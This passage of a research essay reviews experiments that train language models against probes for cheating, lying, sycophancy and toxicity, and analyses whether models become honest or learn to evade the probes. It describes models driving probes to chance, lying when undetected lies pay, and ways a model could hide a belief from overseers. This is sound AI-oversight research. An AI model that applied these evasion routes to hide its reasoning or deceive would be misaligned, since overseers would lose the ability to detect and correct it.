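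The original reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't establish this, because no change to the trained model's activations could have raised its reward. It does show that a probe can still work after about 360 updates of reinforcement learning if the model gains no reward by evading it.

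*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared using a probe to label training data with training through the probe's gradients, on a much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. In the first method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, a probe at layer 20 picked the least and most toxic, and preference training favoured the least toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.977 and retrained probes had 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier picked the replies instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but retrained probes reached only 0.770. Training can therefore make a property harder for probes to detect even when no probe is used in training, although this result comes from one noisy run.

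Wehner and Fritz's second method trained the model on toxic comments while sending gradients through a probe that penalised toxic activations. Toxic replies rose to 35% with the penalty and 38% without it, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, and retrained probes reached 0.973. They think that training mostly lowered all the probe's scores together, which barely affects their ranking.

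They also fitted ten probes to different sets of 500 examples from the same source. The average cosine between pairs of probes was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. This is further evidence that very different directions can detect the same property.

### How fast behaviour and representations change

Even without a probe, fine-tuning changes behaviour and representations at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then trained the models further on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but still treated those expansions as synonyms when they appeared in the input. They began to lose this ability only after orders of magnitude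 more training.

The explanation is that updates add up faster when they all push the same way than when their directions are random. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η at each update. After t steps, the weight has moved by ηt if every update has the same sign, but typically by only η√t if the signs are random. Moving it by 100η thus takes 100 steps in the first case and about 10,000 in the second. Changing behaviour should take a number of steps proportional to 1/η if a consistent gradient drives it, and changing representations a number proportional to 1/η² if they only drift. Luo and colleagues found both patterns when they varied the learning rate.

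They also changed the loss so that expansions the model had already suppressed no longer affected training. The representations decayed on the same schedule as before, which supports the idea that noise caused the decay. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their starting values could preserve the representations.

The same separation appeared in a model trained first on English and French, then only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. A similar pattern appeared in limited cases in Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models.

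This helps explain the results with probes. If a probe's score serves only as a reward, nothing pushes the activations consistently away from the probe, so they should change more slowly than the behaviour. Gradients through the probe do push them consistently, so the activations can change as fast as the behaviour. This is an inference from Luo and colleagues' theory, since they did not train against probes, but it fits the finding that Fel and colleagues' original probe stopped working within 50 updates.

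The result also supports part of the case for honesty. In Luo and colleagues' account, early fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses features it already has. A liar in the small model becomes honest in the same way: the answering component's weights change while the layer keeps writing b. But the models Luo and colleagues studied had no incentive to keep the old behaviour, whereas a liar might.

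### The results compared

In the table, the values for the number game are balanced accuracies and the other probe values are AUROCs.

| Task and model | Training signal | Behaviour | Original probe | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, Qwen3.5-9B | reward and gradient through the probe | cheating falls from 15% to near 0 | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Number game, Qwen3.5-9B | reward only | cheating falls from 15% to near 0 | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
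| Harmful answers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | gradient through a fixed probe | harmfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.53–0.62 | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, same models | gradient through a refitted probe | harmfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.05–0.07 | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, same models | reward from a frozen copy | harmfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.84–0.85 | – |
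| Sycophancy, OLMo 3 7B | gradient penalty on reliance | stays near its starting level | 0.981 → 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Lying under pressure, Qwen3-14B | gradient through updated probes | honesty rises from 0.47 to 0.63–0.75 | – | 0.98–0.99 |
| False claims, Gemma-3-12B | reward from a frozen copy | 10% fewer from the model itself, 58% with monitoring | works equally well | – |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-1B | preference labels from one probe | toxic replies fall from 23% to 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
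| Toxicity, Gemma-3-1B | gradient through one probe, on toxic text | 35% toxic replies, 38% without the probe | 0.942, 0.974 without the penalty | 0.973 |

Training against a probe can easily make that probe fail, as the rival argument predicts. In the number game and the harmfulness experiments, training with gradients through the probe left it close to chance. However, the information remained linearly readable in every experiment that tested for this. The honesty argument predicts this result if a nonlinear code is hard to learn, but training put little pressure on the models to learn one, because they could satisfy the objective by behaving well.

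In most of these tasks, models lost little or no reward by behaving well. In the number game, the honest route earned as much as cheating, so R_L − R_T was about zero and even a small penalty could make honesty the better-rewarded option. Nothing rewarded harmful answers or false claims. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, by contrast, an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth, and many of the models learned to lie.

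Training on toxic text is the exception in the table, because a model that predicts toxic comments well is likely to write them too. The gradient penalty had almost no effect on behaviour in this case. Wehner and Fritz also tried ten probes with penalties up to 1,000 times as strong, and 32–42% of replies were still toxic. These results are consistent with the claim that representational cost matters little once the unwanted behaviour helps the model do its training task, but a test with 100 prompts on a 1-billion-parameter model is weak support for it.

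### Beliefs that a deceptive model needs

None of these experiments used a probe to penalise a belief that the model needed in order to deceive. A model that cheats at the number game needs to know the number in the forbidden file, but the probe detected the act of opening the file. A model can also write a harmful answer without using any signal that marks the answer as harmful. Training against a probe can remove such a signal more easily than a belief like "the tests failed", which also affects what an agent does next.

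The tests of refitted probes have a related gap. Fel and colleagues mostly had the trained models read fixed texts, such as games played by the untrained model or harmful answers from an existing dataset. For sycophancy, they used templates such as "I stand corrected" for giving in and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response" for holding firm. Any model that understands the text should represent differences like these, so a perfect score doesn't show that a probe could detect a model that gives in while still believing its first answer.

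The honesty experiment comes closer, since a lie on MASK contradicts something the model believes. But the refitted probes scored their AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of the kind used to fit them, in which a model was told to deceive. That figure would not show whether the trained model still told some lies under pressure because the probes missed them.

In a direct test, researchers would have the model work out a fact and use it for several later decisions, and would reward it for misreporting that fact. During training, they would send gradients through a belief probe and refit the probe regularly. They would then check whether the model still lies, whether its later decisions still depend on the true fact, and whether a new linear probe can recover that fact from the lies it tells. They could also vary the number of decisions that depend on the fact to test whether a belief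 with more uses is harder to hide.

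## How model size changes the cost

Most of the language models trained against probes in these experiments had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues call it an open question whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models, which are much larger. In the small model, size can change the comparison between honesty and evasion in several ways, some favouring honesty and others evasion. A larger model has more and wider layers, and it may use each belief in more ways. A probe may also line up better with the direction the model uses, and training may need fewer examples to find an evasion.

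### Wider layers

The table compares two layer widths. The figures come from the formulas of the small model and are not measurements.

| | Width 2,048 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, as a share of the layer | 0.049% | 0.0061% |
| Typical cosine between two random directions | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Probe's AUROC after the belief moves to a random direction (a = 2σ) | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Rank-one change, as a share of a square weight matrix | 0.098% | 0.012% |
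| Twenty decoders of four units each, as a share of the same matrix | 7.8% | 0.98% |

Every form of evasion takes up a smaller share of the wider layer. A second copy of a belief and the decoders for a nonlinear code each take up an eighth of the share they did before. If honesty's only advantage were that evasion uses scarce space, that advantage would shrink as models grow.

A larger model has room to spare only if its number of active features grows more slowly than its width. With 100 other features active at a width of 2,048, interference gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.22. With 800 active at eight times that width, the standard deviation is the same. Each false copy adds less interference in the wider model, but if the model keeps eight times as many, they account for the same share of the interference as before.

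The other measure of cost, the squared change to the weights, doesn't depend on the width d. Honesty required a change of 4, and moving a belief to an unused direction required 2 + k. By this measure, model size affects the cost by changing how many uses the belief has and how those uses overlap.

### More uses for each belief

A larger model may use the same belief in more places, which should make the belief harder to move. But in the earlier calculation, the cost of moving a belief was k + 1 if the components' other inputs were at right angles to each other, and only 2 if they all lay along one direction. Real components probably fall in between, so suppose the cosine between any two components' other inputs is c.

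The layer has to write the belief along a new vector that every component reads at full strength. It can add up the components' own directions and multiply the sum by some number s. Each component then reads s from its own direction and sc from each of the other k − 1, so s has to be 1/(1 + (k − 1)c). The squared length of the new vector is k/(1 + (k − 1)c), and removing the old vector adds 1. The total change is

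1 + k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

| Uses of the belief | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 201 | 67.9 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Limit as uses increase | none | 101 | 11 | 3 |

If the components share any of their other inputs, the cost of moving the belief levels off at 1 + 1/c as the number of uses grows. When c is above 1/3, that limit is below 4, so moving the belief is a smaller change than honesty however many uses the belief has. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in a wider layer, which would lower c and help honesty. But trained components don't read random directions, and none of the experiments described here measured c.

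A larger model may also have more circuits that produce lies. If honesty requires reversing n separate readouts, the total change has size 4n. At c = 0.1, moving the belief never takes a change larger than 11, so evasion is the smaller change once there are three such circuits. More uses per belief therefore favor honesty only if the uses differ in what else they read and the number of lying circuits doesn't also grow.

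### More layers

After training removes a belief from one direction, the belief grows back faster in a deeper model, because every layer below the deletion helps rebuild it. If each layer alone restored 0.1% of what is missing per step, the belief would regain half its strength in about 53 steps with 13 layers below the deletion, and in about 22 steps with 31. Training the larger model at a lower learning rate would offset some of this difference.

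The layers above the probe can also work together to change the answer, so depth could speed up honesty too. The balance may depend on where the overseer puts the probe. A probe in an early layer leaves fewer layers below it to move the belief and more above it to correct the answer, provided the model has already formed the belief by that layer.

### Better probes and faster learners

Cundy and Gleave fitted their lie detector to Llama models of four sizes. Its AUROC rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.989 at 3 billion, 0.993 at 8 billion and 0.995 at 70 billion. They had expected the increase because larger models should represent concepts related to deception more clearly.

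A higher AUROC doesn't by itself show that evasion is harder. It can come from less noise or from a smaller angle between the probe and the direction the model uses, and only the smaller angle makes evasion harder. In the small model, the rise from 0.981 to 0.995 means that the signal along the probe's direction became 24% stronger relative to the noise. If the noise fell and the angle stayed at 45 degrees, removing the part of the belief that the probe reads would still take a change of 1. If the noise stayed the same and the angle fell to 28.6 degrees, the change needed would rise to 3.4, close to the 4 that honesty takes.

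With a better detector, a reward model also has fewer examples from which to learn which lies go undetected. If the scores for lies and truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.981 misses 27% of lies when it flags 1% of truthful answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.995 misses 9%. Among the 58,500 training pairs, the number of undetected lies would fall from about 15,900 to 5,500.

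Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would have the opposite effect. By this estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model would have the advantage if it needed fewer than about a third as many examples as the smallest model to learn which lies go undetected.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers train reasoning models with lower and lower KL coefficients. At Cundy and Gleave's default coefficient of 0.1, one extra unit of reward offsets the penalty for up to 10 nats of divergence from the reference model. At 0.001, it offsets the penalty for up to 1,000 nats.

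### Translating what a larger model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* compares a dishonest reporter, which needs a model of a person with description length H, to an honest one, which needs a translator with description length T. Honesty therefore saves H − T. H stays fixed as the AI grows, but T may grow too. If T exceeds H, a penalty on complexity favours the reporter that simulates a person.

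How soon that happens depends on how T grows. Suppose, for illustration, that T is now 1% of H. If T grows in proportion to the AI's size, the reversal comes when the AI is 100 times larger. If T only doubles with each tenfold increase in size, the reversal comes after between six and seven such increases. If T levels off below H, honesty keeps its advantage at every size. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the AI's concepts descend from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. They accept that this can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches could still make translation longer.

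Developers could delay the reversal by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs few concepts, while a simulator needs the whole model of a person to answer even one question. But T can still outgrow H for a single kind of question if the AI's representation of the answer becomes complicated enough.

Researchers have given opposite accounts of where T is heading. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought models might become less comprehensible as they reached and surpassed human abilities. Fel and colleagues, drawing on more recent work, write that larger models encode abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read. Both could be right if larger models represent the concepts people already have more clearly while also acquiring concepts that people lack.

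One reader of the ELK report objected that H should grow too, because the simulated person would have AI assistants that improve with more compute. The reply was that this may well be true, but there could be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best theory a person can reach by doing science. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the AI, and so add little that it doesn't already contain. In a related exchange, another participant suggested that the translator might never be more complex than the AI plus a term for the human's model. The translator's complexity would then always be manageable, for instance 0.1% of the AI's, but 0.1% of a large enough AI's complexity is still more than H.

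Under a limit on computation time, by contrast, the time honesty saves can keep growing with model size, because the translator reuses inference that the AI has already done, and a larger AI has done more of it. This requires training questions that get harder as the AI grows. If a fixed amount of inference answers all of them, the simulator's running time stops rising while the translator has ever more variables to search. The translator eventually becomes slower, and the time limit also favors the simulator. Developers choose the questions, so they can influence which outcome occurs.

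The gap between T and H also matters after a reversal. Some proposals try to identify a simulator by checking whether it helps with other tasks that involve predicting people. The Alignment Research Center points out that if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a simulator scrambled so that it doesn't help with those tasks would still be simpler and faster than translation. A larger gap allows more complex scrambling before the simulator loses that advantage.

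When a developer trains a model against a probe, the overseer supplies the translation, so only H is still relevant to the model. A model that keeps a convincing false account has to predict what the overseer will accept. If that took 100 million parameters, it would use 10% of a 1-billion-parameter model but only 0.1% of a 100-billion-parameter one. The false account therefore takes up a smaller share of a larger model, much as a second copy of a belief does.

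### Comparisons across sizes

Cundy and Gleave repeated their reinforcement learning runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the same training settings. All three became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. At lower detection rates, the results varied so much between runs that Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size.

The models were compared at equal detection rates, which removes the advantage of the larger models' better detectors, so any remaining difference should mostly reflect how well each model learned to evade. Evasion showed no trend with model size, which is weak evidence against larger models learning it more easily, at least between 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models evaded by changing their wording, so the runs don't measure how hard it is to hide a belief.

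*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which share a basic architecture. The probes learned to distinguish answers the model gave when told to be honest from answers it gave when told to lie. Kumar then tested them on answers in eight unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk and formal academic prose.

| Model | Width | Layers | AUROC in the original style | Average AUROC in unfamiliar styles |
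|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 26 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 34 | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 48 | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

In the original style, scores are already close to the maximum for the smallest model, so they can't show whether deception becomes easier to read as models get larger. However, Boxo and colleagues (2025), whose results Kumar cites, found that their probes were close to chance on Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9 on models with 7 to 14 billion.

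The largest Gemma's fall to chance disappeared in a second experiment, so it is weak evidence that size makes probes fragile. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the earlier decline came from narrow training data. The choice of layer must have mattered too, because the second experiment read the 27B model at layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, even a probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles, compared with 0.916 for the 4B model.

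Kumar also trained probes on each of three kinds of deception, tested them on the other two, and concluded that the kinds become more separate as models grow. The scores don't clearly support this. In the 27B model, a probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. This is far below chance, so reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.853. Reversing every probe that scores below 0.5 gives averages over the six transfers of 0.63, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest.

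It's also unclear what the probes detected. In the main dataset, 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may have been correct, because the models hadn't followed the instruction to lie. Kumar checked these answers separately for the 4B and 27B models, and the probes classed them as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. The probes may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lies. Kumar didn't train any model against a probe, so the models were under no training pressure to hide anything from one.

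*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compares five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari trained one version of each on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then fitted probes to tell the two versions apart. On a new set of questions, the probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.007 for four models but fell by 0.087 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. Size might explain this drop, but Pythia also belongs to an older family and was trained with different settings and fewer examples than most of the others. The training also didn't require the models to retain the right answer while giving the wrong one.

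Of these researchers, only Fel and colleagues put pressure on a model's representations at several sizes. They applied their sycophancy penalty to OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At every size, the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while the model gained the usual abilities. The best penalty strengths were between 0.1 and 1 at all three sizes.

A similar penalty strength doesn't mean a similar cost, because the penalty depends on the size of the activations and on how strongly the output responds to them, and both can change with scale. The models could also satisfy the penalty by ceasing to rely on sycophancy, so they didn't have to keep that information and hide it. The comparison is weaker still because the 13-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier OLMo generation. Ordinary training also raised sycophancy less in the largest model,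 which makes its result less certain. Fel and colleagues used only one run, on the 7-billion-parameter model, to test whether probes still worked after training.

### Measuring the cost of hiding a belief

A direct measurement would require forcing models of several sizes to keep using a belief while hiding it from linear probes. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment.

A small transformer reads noisy evidence about a hidden bit b, so it has to infer b rather than copy it. It then answers k questions, each combining b with a different fact. It also reports a value for b to an overseer, and training always rewards the false value. Because the report has to stay false, the model can't satisfy the probe by becoming honest, so any cost comes from hiding the belief.

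The researchers would keep the task and k fixed and vary width and depth separately. Existing model families aren't enough because their width and depth usually increase together, as in Gemma 3. The researchers would first train each model to the same task loss. They would then add a penalty through a linear probe halfway up the network, refit the probe after every update, and continue until newly fitted probes stay near an AUROC of 0.5 on held-out examples. A score near 0 wouldn't count, since reversing the probe's sign would reveal the belief.

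The probe has to work equally well at every width. A linear probe on a wider layer has more weights to fit, so with a fixed number of labelled examples it might fail for lack of data. The number of examples should therefore grow with the width.

The cost would be measured as the increase in loss on the k questions and as the squared change to the weights, in total and for each layer. Fel and colleagues have already compared weights layer by layer to find where their sycophancy penalty acted. Training may change the weights more than it has to, so the experiment would also penalise weight changes and raise that penalty until the model can no longer hide b. The weight change in the last run that still hides b gives an upper estimate of the smallest change needed. Researchers could then train the same starting model to report b truthfully and compare the two costs.

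Some of the change would come from further training alone. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning changed the activations in a way that a probe could detect almost perfectly from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. A control model should therefore train for the same number of updates against a probe for random labels. The researchers would also need to check that the model still uses b, by reversing the evidence and seeing whether its k answers change as they should. If they don't, the model has lost the belief rather than hidden it.

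Repeating the experiment with different values of k would test the argument from many uses. If only one layer is probed, the model could decode b just above that layer and share the result, so the cost should barely depend on k. If every later layer is probed too, each component would need its own decoder, and the cost should rise with k. To apply the results to real language models, researchers would also have to count how many components use a given belief at each model size and measure how much those components' other inputs overlap. Gemma 3 would suit this, since its four sizes share one architecture.
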